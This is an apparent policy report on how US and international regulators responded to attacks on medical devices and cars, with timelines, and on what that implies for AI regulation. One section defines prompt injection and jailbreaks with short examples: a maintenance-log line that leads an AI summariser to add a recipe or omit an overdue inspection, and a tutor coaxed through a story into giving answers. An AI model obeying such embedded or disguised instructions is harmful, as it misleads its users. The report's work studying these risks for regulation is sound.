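# How safety regulators have responded to new kinds of attack, and what that implies for language attacks on AI

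## What safety regulators can do, and what counts as a new class of attack

Safety regulators are public bodies that set the terms on which dangerous products and services may operate. They approve pacemakers for sale, make manufacturers repair cars already on the road, and set the precautions that power companies and pipeline operators must take. Legislators gave them most of their powers with accidents in mind, such as those caused by worn parts, design mistakes or tired operators. Regulators have had to adapt because, over the past two decades, security researchers and then real attackers have shown that people can cause the same kinds of harm on purpose by manipulating digital controls.

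A language attack, the latest form of manipulation, makes an AI system misbehave through the meaning of the text, speech or images it receives, not through a flaw in its code. Some evidence about how regulators will respond comes from older cases involving medical devices, cars, the electricity grid, pipelines and water systems, nuclear plants and aircraft, and industrial machinery. To compare these cases, we need to know what a regulator can do and have a fixed set of events to count from.

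### Accidents and adversaries

Much of the equipment in these cases is operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and pumps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes building automation, transport systems and door access controls in the term. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, a sensor and controller that stop a pump when pressure climbs protect people only if the controller works. A thick pipe wall also protects people, but it is not functional safety because it does not depend on such a system.

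An engineer who assesses such a controller lists the ways its parts can fail, estimates how often each failure happens, and adds protection until the remaining risk is tolerable. The usual protection is redundancy. If a shutdown system fails to act once in a thousand demands, two systems that fail independently will both fail once in a million, because their probabilities multiply. Independence is never perfect, since one flood can disable both systems. Engineers correct for such shared causes, but they estimate that correction from the frequency of past failures too.

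Multiplying the failure probabilities of two systems assumes that they fail independently, but an attacker can make them fail together. If both run the same software, someone who knows how to disable one can disable both in the same minute, so the chance that both fail, given an attack, is close to the chance that one does. Engineers also can't estimate the frequency of attacks from past failures, because it depends on who wants the damage, what resources they would need, and whether somebody has already published the method. Protections against honest mistakes are affected too. Designers guard against careless operators with clear displays and interlocks, on the assumption that the display shows the true state of the plant, but an attacker can falsify the display.

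Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, illustrated the difference with two computers. Murphy's computer has to work despite random errors. Satan's computer, a phrase he credits to Ross Anderson and Roger Needham, has to work while an intelligent opponent keeps trying to make it fail as badly as possible at the worst moment. Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of the ‘Internet of Things’*, a study for the European Commission, judged that guarding against malice is much more complex than making a car crashworthy.

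Some regulators left attackers out of their risk calculations. *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986) set out the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) view of how safe reactors should be. According to a later NRC paper, those goals apply to reactor accidents and do not address sabotage, which the commission handled under separate rules on guards and barriers. A citizens' group then argued in court that the commission should have considered sabotage risk in an environmental review, and lost. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the ruling, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the judges accepted that the risk-assessment techniques of the time gave no meaningful basis for measuring the risk. The commission's position was defensible because nobody had a good estimate, but leaving a risk out of a calculation has the same effect on the result as setting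 it to zero.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, now asks manufacturers for both kinds of analysis. Its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) treats security risk management as a separate process from safety risk management, because the possible harms and the factors in the assessment can differ. A device with a large software risk may carry a small cybersecurity risk, or the reverse. The FDA also wants manufacturers to check that a safeguard against one risk does not create another. For example, a password that keeps strangers out of an infusion pump can also keep out a nurse who needs to use it quickly.

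### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

In this report, guidance means a regulator's published recommendations, which are not legally binding by themselves. A binding rule is a statute, regulation, mandatory standard or order whose breach can lead to a penalty or keep a product off the market. The table ranks the available instruments by legal force and describes mainly US practice.

| Instrument | Who can start it | Procedure | Enforcement |
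|---|---|---|---|
| New reading of an existing duty | The regulator's staff | None beyond announcing or applying the reading | The old duty's penalties, if a court accepts the reading |
| Guidance | The regulator | Often a draft and a comment period; less for minor revisions | None directly |
| Industry standard | A standards body, sometimes at a regulator's request | Committee drafting and a vote | Buyers and insurers, unless a law makes the standard mandatory |
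| Recall or defect finding | The manufacturer or the regulator | Evidence of a defect in a particular product; a hearing if the manufacturer disputes it | Repair, replacement or withdrawal, with penalties for refusal |
| Emergency order | A regulator or minister with a statutory power to act urgently | A finding of urgency; no prior public comment; normally a time limit | Penalties from the day the order takes effect |
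| Regulation | The regulator, within powers that legislators have granted | Published proposal, public comment, final text with reasons | Fines, or loss of a licence or approval |
| New statute | Legislators | Passage through the legislature | Whatever penalties and new powers the legislators choose |

The first row is placed where it is because the claim that the old duty extends to attackers is weak, even though the duty itself is already binding. US device makers, for example, have long had to validate their software and manage risk as part of quality control. The FDA reads those duties to mean that manufacturers may need to establish cybersecurity processes, and it classes the exploitation of known vulnerabilities among "reasonably foreseeable failure modes". The FDA needed no new law for that reading, but a company could still dispute it in court, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision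 in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* US judges no longer defer to an agency's view of an ambiguous statute.

The practical weight of guidance depends on the power of the body that issues it. The FDA explains that "should" in its guidance marks a recommendation, and that a company may take another approach that satisfies the law. But the FDA also decides whether a medical device goes on sale, so a company that departs from the guidance must persuade the agency's reviewers. Agencies can also revise guidance quickly. The FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance replaced a version only seven months old. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the FDA issued the new text as "Level 2" guidance, a category for minor policy changes and technical clarifications.

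CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) has less enforcement power behind it. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued the document with eight other agencies, most of them from allied countries. The agencies list prompt injection, one kind of language attack, among the risks specific to AI. They also advise that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology. They describe all action under the document as voluntary, and CISA does not approve products, so it cannot withhold approval from anyone who ignores the advice. An opinion on drug testing at reactors, which the NRC printed in 1986, contains the general objection to such documents, which is that policy statements, unlike rules, are not enforceable.

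Industry standards start out voluntary but can become law when a regulation incorporates them by reference. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has required the device makers it covers to follow ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management. The regulation specifies the 2016 edition, so the text was about ten years old when it became binding in the United States, and a newer edition would not replace it automatically.

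Recalls matter most where regulators act after products are sold. US car makers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can force a recall if a model proves defective. The European Union relies more on type approval, in which officials must approve a product's design before any unit is sold. Leverett and colleagues note that most technical standards for cars come from a United Nations body, the UNECE, and that EU law makes them binding. Type approval lets a regulator require protection against an attack in all new designs, whereas a recall covers one product at a time and may leave the same weakness in another manufacturer's products.

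An emergency order is a binding instruction that a regulator issues without the usual public comment, normally for a limited time. The US Transportation Security Administration, for example, can issue security directives to pipeline companies this way. Skipping public comment lets the regulator act faster, but it loses a chance to find impractical demands before they take effect.

A statute can change what all the other instruments are able to do. In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the US law on medical devices. Applicants for approval of an internet-capable device must now show that it meets cybersecurity requirements, and failure to maintain adequate security processes is a prohibited act. Congress also authorised the FDA to add requirements by regulation, without obliging it to. The FDA's guidance thereby gained a second function, since it now helps companies meet a statutory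 duty. (European usage differs here: an EU "regulation" on product safety is usually legislation passed by the European Parliament and Council, and so belongs in the bottom row of the table.)

These steps can happen out of order. A regulator can issue an emergency order before any regulation, and a legislature can pass a statute while the first guidance is still in draft.

### When an attack belongs to a new class

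A class of attack is a method that works on many products because they share a design assumption, and it is new if the safety analyses for those products did not cover it. For example, designers of cars' internal networks assumed that only the car's own components would send messages over them, so anyone who gains access to such a network can exploit that assumption in many makes of car. A flaw in a single product is not a new class of attack, because the manufacturer can resolve it by repairing that product.

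Language attacks meet this test. The shared assumption is that a system will not follow commands in text it reads as information. Prompt injection is a language attack that gets an AI system to follow an attacker's instructions. NIST (2025) defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in material the system reads, such as an email or a maintenance log. For example, a pump station might use an AI assistant to summarise its log each morning. If a technician, as a joke, adds a line telling any AI that reads the log to end its summary with a pancake recipe, the supervisor could get one the next morning. An attacker could use the same method to make the assistant leave out an overdue inspection.

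A jailbreak is a language attack in which the user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a company trains a homework tutor to give hints but not answers. A pupil asks it for a short story in which a teacher reads the answer key aloud, and the tutor writes the story with the correct answers in it. In an indirect injection, the attacker is instead a third party, and NIST points out that the primary user is often the one harmed. This difference matters when a regulator has to decide whom to protect and whom to hold responsible. An attacker can also combine the two by hiding a jailbreak inside a document.

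### Five dates and two clocks

Five dates make it possible to compare one case with another.

1. First public demonstration: somebody shows in public that the attack works. A warning that it might work does not count.
2. First disruption or harm: an attack outside any test visibly interrupts a service or hurts someone. The WannaCry malware of May 2017, which led several UK hospitals to suspend emergency admissions, qualifies whether or not anyone can trace an injury to it.
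3. First guidance: a regulator publishes recommendations about the attack, in final form if there was a draft.
4. First binding rule in force: the duty begins to apply. Section 524B became law on 29 December 2022 but took effect on 29 March 2023, and the later date is the one to use.
5. First enforcement: a regulator imposes a penalty, refuses an approval, or secures a recall that the law obliges the manufacturer to make, because protection against the attack was inadequate.

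An old general duty does not count as the first binding rule, even if a regulator later reads it broadly, because many cases would then start with a rule older than the attack. Strong recommendations count as guidance, even when others describe them as orders. In 2015, for example, the FDA strongly recommended that hospitals stop using Hospira's Symbiq infusion pump, about a year after a researcher showed that an attacker could reach it over wifi and change the dose. Leverett and colleagues call this step an order, but it is classed as guidance here.

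Time from demonstration is the interval between the first public proof that an attack works and a given regulatory step. There is a legal argument for starting the count there. A person who sues over a defective product generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and Leverett and colleagues argue that a manufacturer can hardly call a type of vulnerability unforeseeable once someone has published a tool for finding it. Their argument concerns liability in court and a published tool, and a conference talk without code is weaker notice. Still, after a public demonstration, neither the industry nor its regulator can easily claim they didn't know the attack was possible.

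Time from disruption is the interval between the first attack that visibly disrupts a service or causes harm and the same regulatory step. It measures the response to damage, while time from demonstration also includes the response to a warning. Suppose researchers demonstrate an attack in 2007, criminals first use it in 2017, and a binding rule takes effect in 2018. The regulator took eleven years from demonstration and one year from disruption. Suppose another regulator acts five years after a demonstration, with no attack in between. Comparing the first regulator's one year with the second's five would make the first look faster, but measured from demonstration, it took more than twice as long. Sometimes the first public demonstration is itself a disruptive attack, so both intervals start on the same day. If no disruption has occurred, time from disruption has not started, and it would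 be wrong to record it as zero.

Many cases are still open, meaning that the regulatory step had not happened by December 2026 and only a minimum duration is known. Leaving these cases out makes regulators look faster than they are. For example, if two steps took three and five years and a third has still not happened after twelve, the two completed steps average four years, but all three will average at least six years and eight months.

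## Medical devices in the United States

The FDA published advice on the security of medical devices three years before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack on one. *Cybersecurity for Networked Medical Devices Containing Off-the-Shelf (OTS) Software* (2005) is a short set of questions and answers for manufacturers of devices that can connect to a network and contain off-the-shelf software, such as a standard operating system. The agency was concerned about viruses and worms, which spread to any vulnerable computer they can reach.

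In 2005, the FDA explained manufacturers' existing duties and added no new ones. Its quality rules already required them to look for problems in their products and correct them. A security patch was a design change, so manufacturers had to validate it before release. They were also responsible for the whole device, including software bought from others. They usually wouldn't need to report a patch or get a new FDA review for it. This was useful because a company that expected a new review for every patch would have had a reason to patch rarely.

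The 2005 advice did little to protect against an attacker who, unlike a worm, chooses a particular patient's device and sends it commands.

### The defibrillator and the insulin pump

On 12 March 2008, a group of computer scientists and a cardiologist announced that they had taken control of an implantable defibrillator (University of Washington, *Researchers Hack Defibrillators*, 2008). This device sits under the skin of the chest, paces the heart and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Clinicians adjust it by radio with a machine called a programmer. Daniel Halperin and colleagues tested a defibrillator that was not in a patient's body. They recorded the signals between it and a programmer with an oscilloscope and a software radio, a general-purpose transmitter and receiver controlled by a computer. They worked out the message format and then sent their own commands.

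The attack worked because the defibrillator transmitted its data unencrypted and accepted commands from unauthorised equipment. An attacker could reprogram it to deliver potentially deadly shocks or drain its battery, according to Robertson's summary in *Insulin pumps, monitors vulnerable to hacking* (2011). The researchers tested one common model, and only from a few centimetres away. They proposed three defences that draw no power from the implant's battery. Tadayoshi Kohno, a team member, told patients not to worry, and said in a University of Washington statement that the researchers knew of no patient harmed by a malicious attack.

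The next well-known demonstration worked from much farther away, up to about 60 metres from the patient. Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher with diabetes, experimented on his own insulin pump and described the results at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 4 August 2011. Patients could operate the pump with a remote control, and Radcliffe found that he could make it respond to a stranger's remote. He needed a USB device that anyone could buy on eBay or from a medical supplier. He learned how to give the pump instructions by watching the data that a computer sent to it through this device.

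Radcliffe also attacked the monitors that show a patient's blood sugar. He recorded the wireless signal from the sensor and rebroadcast it at higher power, so the monitor kept displaying old readings. He said this could work from half a mile away with a strong enough antenna. A patient who trusted the display would take the wrong dose of insulin, even if no one had tampered with the pump.

An industry association replied that the risk of such an attack was extraordinarily small, and that patients would run a greater risk by not monitoring their blood sugar. The comparison was reasonable for an individual patient in 2011, but it did not justify leaving the next generation of pumps unprotected. Radcliffe at first withheld the manufacturer's name. Three weeks later he identified it as Medtronic and said the company had ignored his calls and emails (Robertson, 2011, *Insulin pump maker identified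 after hacking talk*). Medtronic had told customers they could protect themselves by turning off the pump's wireless function, but Radcliffe replied that the function he had exploited could not be turned off.

The demonstrations led members of Congress to ask how the FDA had approved these products. According to *Medical Devices* (2012), a staff paper from the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, three representatives requested an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Medical Devices* (2012), published that August, examined the FDA's reviews of a defibrillator in 2001 and an insulin pump in 2006, both with known vulnerabilities. According to ECRI's *GAO* (2012), the FDA had considered unintentional threats to the two devices' information security but not intentional ones. In four of the eight areas of security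 that GAO examined, including risk management, the FDA had considered neither kind of threat, according to Becker's ASC.

The FDA explained that it had not considered intentional threats "a realistic possibility until recently", according to a passage of the GAO report reprinted in Caffeine Security's *FDA Fails to Properly Evaluate Medical Device Security per U.S. GAO Report* (2012). A year before the 2006 review, the FDA had told manufacturers that its quality rules covered security vulnerabilities. So the agency already had some legal basis for asking about attackers, but its reviewers did not use it.

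The GAO recommended that the FDA widen its reviews, and FDA officials said they would examine intentional threats in new applications. Experts the GAO consulted cautioned that security measures can make a device perform worse. For example, encryption uses battery power, and replacing an implant's battery requires surgery.

### Guidance, a warning and a recall

In June 2013 the FDA issued a draft of its first guidance on the security information that manufacturers should include in applications, and a public notice urging manufacturers and hospitals to protect devices against cyberattack. The final version of the guidance followed in October 2014. Al-Faruque (2023) noted in *FDA premarket cybersecurity guidance clarifies SBOM requirements* that it was only nine pages long and lacked detail on matters such as threat modelling, in which designers work through how an attacker might compromise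 a product.

The FDA also had to deal with devices that hospitals had already bought. In July 2015 it advised hospitals to stop using the Symbiq pump, after the manufacturer, Hospira, and an independent researcher had confirmed the dosing flaw. The American Hospital Association (2015) relayed the warning to its members and noted that the FDA knew of no unauthorised access in a health care setting. Hospira pointed out that an attacker would first have to get through the hospital's own firewalls, according to Snell & Wilmer's *FDA Issues Unprecedented Alert Over Medical Device Cyber Security Risk*.

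The warning was a departure for the FDA, as the law firm's title indicates, but it was a weak test of what the agency could make a company do. Hospira had announced in May 2013 that it would retire the Symbiq for business reasons, according to MD+DI's *Medical Device Makers Have No More Cybersecurity Excuses*. The company therefore had little to lose, and hospitals bore most of the cost of switching pumps.

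The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) gave manufacturers general advice on devices already in use. The FDA separated vulnerabilities with a controlled risk, meaning that the remaining chance of patient harm is acceptable, from those with an uncontrolled risk. Manufacturers could handle controlled risks through routine updates, but uncontrolled risks called for prompt action. Congress later used similar language in its statute.

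The largest security recall of this period began in 2016, when Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when its targets' share prices fall, published research by the security company MedSec on heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. Abbott bought St. Jude the following January. In August 2017 Abbott announced a voluntary recall of 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, according to Mezher (2017), *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*. In total, about 750,000 devices had the security flaw, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*. Clinic staff could install new firmware, the software built into the device, without surgery.

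CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) describes three weaknesses that the firmware addressed. A nearby attacker could bypass the check that a command comes from authorised equipment. The pacemakers also placed no limit on "wake-up" signals, so an attacker could drain the battery by sending them repeatedly. Some models transmitted patient information unencrypted. Exploiting the flaws took a high level of skill.

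Installing the update took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at 67 beats a minute. Abbott put the rate of each complication, such as lost settings or a device that stopped working, well below 1 per cent. But among 465,000 patients, even a complication in one update out of a thousand would have affected 465 people, and nobody knew of any attack. The American Hospital Association (2017) passed on the FDA's advice that doctors discuss the update with patients at their next regular visit and decide case by case, though doctors had no estimate of the risk from an attacker. Patients who depended on their pacemaker for every beat were to have the update where staff could provide temporary pacing. In April 2018 Abbott extended the fix to 11 families of implantable defibrillators (Mulero, 2018).

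In March 2019, eleven years after the Halperin study of a Medtronic defibrillator, the FDA warned of vulnerabilities in the radio link of Medtronic's implantable heart devices. In June, nearly eight years after Radcliffe's talk, it recommended that patients replace certain Medtronic insulin pumps. Both notices appear on the FDA's *Cybersecurity* web page, which lists 18 alerts and updates from 2013 to 2025. The agency states that it knows of no injury or death from a cybersecurity incident in any of these cases, and of no deliberate attack on a specific device in clinical use. This is good evidence that such attacks are rare, but weaker evidence that none has happened, because an attack can look like a malfunction if a pump keeps no record of who sent a command.

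### What section 524B requires

Congress enacted section 524B in December 2022. It applies to "cyber devices". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines a cyber device as one that includes software its manufacturer has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA reads the internet condition broadly. A device meets it by having a USB port, a Bluetooth radio, or the magnetic link that some implants use to communicate with a programming device, even if the manufacturer never intended an internet connection.

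A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device has four obligations.

1. **A plan for after the sale.** The manufacturer must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities in a reasonable time. The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a procedure for receiving reports of flaws from outsiders and for telling users about them. Radcliffe had been trying to find such a channel at Medtronic in 2011.
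2. **Secure processes and patches.** The manufacturer must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems, such as update servers, are secure. It must supply patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it can justify. For critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks, it must supply them as soon as possible. The FDA expects the regular cycle to depend on risk, so a surgical robot would normally need a shorter one than a networked thermometer.
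3. **A software bill of materials.** The manufacturer must list the device's software components, including commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf ones.
4. **Further requirements.** The manufacturer must comply with anything else that the FDA requires by regulation to demonstrate security.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a device's software, much as a food label lists ingredients. Most devices contain code that the manufacturer did not write, and a flaw in one popular component can affect products from dozens of companies. In December 2021, for example, attackers were exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a free component that programs use to keep records of events. A hospital with machine-readable lists for all its devices could have searched them for Log4j the same day. Without the lists, it would have had to ask each manufacturer, and some manufacturers would have had to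 check their own products first. A list doesn't fix flaws, and it can't be used to find flaws in the manufacturer's own code.

An earlier version of this idea, in a 2018 FDA draft, asked for a list of hardware as well as software, and manufacturers objected that it was too burdensome. The agency dropped the hardware in a second draft in April 2022. The final guidance, published in September 2023, also asked manufacturers to state how long each component's supplier would support it. The process took five years, and Congress passed the statute before the FDA had finished.

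The statute took effect on 29 March 2023, but the FDA gave companies six months to adapt. The agency checks whether an application is complete before its experts review it, and can refuse an incomplete one. Until 1 October 2023, it would work with applicants rather than immediately refuse an application just because the new security information was missing (JD Supra, 2023). After that date, it could refuse such an application without reviewing it.

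Refusal to accept is a powerful sanction because the FDA only has to notice that a document is missing. It doesn't have to show that the device is dangerous, wait for an incident or go to court, and the company cannot sell the device until it supplies the document. However, a complete set of documents can still describe an insecure device.

Many new medical devices reach the market by a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption to resist a recently discovered threat. If the manufacturer can't supply adequate test data, the FDA would probably find in its full review that the software is not equivalent to the older product and keep it off the market. Manufacturers can therefore no longer rely on copying the security of a device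 already on sale.

The agency has also become more specific about testing. In its February 2026 guidance, it recommends penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the product, and asks how independent the testers were from the developers. The guidance explains that a manufacturer may leave a software defect alone if it is unlikely to matter, but may have to fix the same defect if an attacker could exploit it. The agency is also concerned about harm to many patients at once. RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, again* quotes the agency's example from the 2025 edition, in which all the bedside monitors on a network restart together and there aren't enough staff to watch every patient. The guidance covers devices with software in general, and the FDA has published separate documents on AI-enabled ones.

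### Why the FDA wanted a statute

Much of section 524B was already in the FDA's advice. Jessica Wilkerson, a senior cyber policy adviser at the agency, told Al-Faruque that vulnerability plans, patching and the software list had all been part of its guidance and general approach before Congress acted. The FDA had always been able to reject a device it judged unsafe, and it could also enforce its quality rules against a company. In April 2017 it sent Abbott a warning letter for, among other violations, failing to include the findings of an outside security assessment in the company's own risk assessments.

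Even so, the FDA said in its Medical Device Safety Action Plan of April 2018 that it was considering new powers to require manufacturers to build in the ability to patch their products and to supply a software bill of materials. Its existing powers had several weaknesses. Manufacturers could treat guidance as optional and dispute each recommendation, as companies did with the 2018 draft. To reject a device over poor security, the FDA had to link the security flaw to safety or effectiveness, which is difficult when no patient has ever been harmed. The quality rules also did not mention software bills of materials or a schedule for patches.

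Congress dealt with these points directly. Section 524B lets the FDA deny authorisation on cybersecurity grounds alone, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation*. The ban on letting security processes lapse also lets the agency act against companies after approval. The statute became more valuable after the *Loper Bright* decision because it means the FDA no longer has to base its demands for a patching plan or a software list on a broad reading of general quality rules.

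The earlier guidance still had some effect. By 2022 the FDA had eight years of experience with security reviews under the 2014 text, and Congress could write a short statute because the agency and the industry had already argued over the details. The statute mattered most for manufacturers that had not followed the guidance, since those that had followed it had less to change.

### Enforcement

The clearest financial penalty came from the Department of Justice, which announced on 31 July 2025 that Illumina, a maker of DNA-reading machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act. This law lets the government recover money from companies that make false claims for federal funds, and lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds. According to the department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*,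 the company had sold vulnerable machines to federal agencies between February 2016 and September 2023 without an adequate security programme, and had falsely claimed that the software met recognised security standards. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director who brought the suit, received $1.9 million. The settlement includes no finding of liability.

The government did not allege that anyone had broken into the machines. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* (2025) reported that the government considered the claims false whether or not a breach had occurred. If courts accept that theory, it removes the largest obstacle to penalties for poor security, which is the absence of known victims. But the case has a narrow reach because it concerned sales to the government and began with an insider who knew what the company had failed to do. The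 settlement was also a small fraction of Illumina's annual revenue, which exceeds $4 billion.

The Illumina case does not show section 524B in use either. Morgan Lewis points out that the complaint and settlement both rely on the FDA's older quality rules and don't mention the new requirements. The firm expects the statute to make similar cases easier, because companies now make explicit statements to the FDA about their products' security, and the Justice Department can check whether those statements were true.

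The FDA's enforcement is harder to measure. The agency does not normally publish the applications it refuses, so there is no public count of devices refused over security since October 2023. Refusals could be common, or companies could be supplying the required documents to avoid them. The Abbott recall doesn't show how strictly the FDA enforces its rules, since the company made it voluntarily.

### Devices already in use

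Critics of the statute say it leaves older devices exposed. Its main duties begin when a manufacturer submits an application, so a pump that the FDA cleared in 2021 can stay in use without a patching plan or a software list. If a hospital keeps its pumps for ten years, some of these will still be in use in the early 2030s. Many can't be fixed remotely, and some can't be fixed by software at all. In 2021, for example, Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps needed hardware changes to close a vulnerability, and hospitals had to rely on temporary precautions until replacements arrived.

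The FDA keeps its existing authority over the safety of devices approved before section 524B became law, because Congress provided that the section does not reduce it. The section also applies to an older device when its manufacturer changes it enough to need a new application. Even if the change has nothing to do with security, such as a new material, the manufacturer must supply a security plan and a software list, and the FDA will take known security concerns into account.

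This answer works best for products that manufacturers are still developing. Morgan Lewis notes that old devices that no one can patch will be unable to meet the requirements, that the statute makes no exception for them, and that the 2025 guidance does not explain what their manufacturers should do. Congress allowed the FDA to exempt types of device, but an exemption would leave the weakness in place. The rule could also discourage a useful improvement if the manufacturer would have to redesign the whole product to get it approved. For a device that nobody modifies, the FDA can only do what it did for the Symbiq and the Medtronic pumps, which is to issue a warning and recommend a replacement. The objection is therefore largely correct, and the gap will close only as hospitals and patients replace their old devices.

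### The five dates

The attack considered here is the deliberate manipulation of a medical device through its digital connections. The 2005 guidance does not count as the first on this attack because it concerned viruses and worms in off-the-shelf software. The June 2013 notice is also excluded because it accompanied a draft. Including it would make the date of the first guidance about 16 months earlier.

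WannaCry, in May 2017, counts as the first disruption, though it is an imperfect fit. It disabled medical devices as well as hospital computers, but it was a kind of worm the FDA had described in 2005, and it was not designed to target devices such as pumps or pacemakers. If only targeted manipulation of a device counted, there would be no disruption yet to measure from.

The enforcement date is the least certain of the five. The Illumina settlement resolved a case about inadequate security, but the Justice Department brought that case under a procurement law. The FDA may also have issued an earlier refusal without publishing it.

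| Event | Date | Time from demonstration | Time from disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public demonstration: Halperin and colleagues' defibrillator study | 12 March 2008 | – | – |
| First disruption: WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 9.2 years | – |
| First guidance: final premarket guidance | 2 October 2014 | 6.6 years | 2.6 years before the disruption |
| First binding rule in force: section 524B | 29 March 2023 | 15.0 years | 5.9 years |
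| First documented enforcement: Illumina settlement | 31 July 2025 | 17.4 years | 8.2 years |

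## Cars in the United States and under United Nations rules

Regulators faced much the same problem with cars as with medical devices, about two years later. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had no equivalent of the FDA's application review, where it could have asked about security, but in July 2015 it applied its existing recall power to a security flaw. European countries and partners such as Japan and Korea instead wrote a detailed rule through the United Nations and required new models to meet it before approval.

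### From the internal network to a phone call

A modern car contains dozens of small computers that control parts such as the engine, brakes and door locks. These computers exchange messages over shared internal networks. In cars from 2010, any component on such a network could effectively reach all the others.

At a security conference in Oakland, California, on 19 May 2010, researchers from two universities presented an attack on a complete car, according to UC San Diego's *CNS Researchers Identify Potential Network Security Risks of Modern Automobiles*. The University of Washington's *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010) lists Karl Koscher on the team, along with Tadayoshi Kohno, who had worked on the defibrillator study. Once connected to the car's internal network, the researchers could override its computer controls, and could apply or release individual brakes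 whatever the driver did.

Critics replied that an attacker would first have to get inside the car and plug something in, and that anyone with such access could cut the brake lines instead. The researchers accepted this criticism and looked for ways in from outside. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues reported taking control of a sedan through the diagnostic equipment that mechanics use, a doctored song on a CD, the Bluetooth link for hands-free calls, and a phone call to the car's built-in modem. The CD attack worked because car makers often connect the player to the same network as more important parts, sometimes just so that it can sound chimes. The phone call worked from any distance, and an attacker could also use the connection to track the car or listen to the people inside.

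The team studied one car model and could not say how many others shared its weaknesses, but they noted that manufacturers build many models on a few common platforms.

The paper did not name the manufacturer, which was General Motors (GM). The researchers had told GM and NHTSA in 2010 that they had broken into OnStar, GM's built-in phone and emergency service, in a 2009 Chevrolet Impala, according to SC Magazine's *Five years later, GM patches OnStar flaw*. Other models used the same generation of OnStar. GM took almost five years to issue a fix to millions of vehicles, according to *Wired magazine* (2015), a post from the University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE). NHTSA did not force a recall in that time, although it already had the legal power it later used against Fiat Chrysler.

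### The Jeep recall

In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took over a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a reporter for *Wired* was driving it. They got in through the touchscreen entertainment system and from there reached the car's other systems. They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, as Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* recounted.

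Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, had known of the weakness for 18 months. The company's chronology, submitted to NHTSA (FCA US, 2015), begins with a penetration test by an outside firm in January 2014. The test showed that someone had left a communications port open by mistake, and that the radio accepted commands through it without checking who sent them. The radio's supplier, Harman, started on a fix immediately. The company began adding improvements to new cars in July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait another year for them.

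The regulatory response took about a week. Miller and Valasek told Fiat Chrysler they planned to publish, and on 15 July the company informed NHTSA that it would issue a service bulletin and write to customers. NHTSA received the researchers' report on 20 July and asked the next day for a formal safety recall. Fiat Chrysler filed one on 23 July, covering about 1.4 million vehicles. Claims Journal called it the first recall prompted by cybersecurity concerns. At about the same time, the mobile carrier blocked access to the open port across its network, which stopped long-range attacks without anyone having to visit a dealer.

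On 24 July NHTSA opened an investigation to check whether the repair fixed the flaw and whether other vehicles had the same radio. NHTSA's *Investigation* (2015) lists no complaints, crashes or injuries, and the only event it reports is the public demonstration. The FDA had struggled to connect a security flaw to safety when no patient had been harmed, but NHTSA needed only to believe that a flaw posed an unreasonable risk.

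Nobody tested that belief in court. Fiat Chrysler's internal committee decided that the vulnerability was not a defect under the Motor Vehicle Safety Act, but that the company would carry out a safety recall anyway out of caution. The company was in a poor position to fight, as within days it agreed to a $105 million penalty over its handling of other recalls. A manufacturer with a better record might have made NHTSA prove its case.

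Fiat Chrysler's 18 months of silence are a bigger problem for the defect power than the legal dispute. Manufacturers must tell NHTSA about a flaw within five days of finding that it poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Fiat Chrysler treated this one as a product improvement, so in its view the deadline never began. NHTSA acted quickly once it knew, but it found out only because two outsiders were about to give a conference talk.

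NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) records that Fiat Chrysler had fixed 98.6 per cent of the recalled vehicles (1,397,612 of 1,416,832) by July 2017. A smaller recall for security weaknesses in the company's radios covered another 7,810 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-508* (2016).

### Advice, bills and no standard

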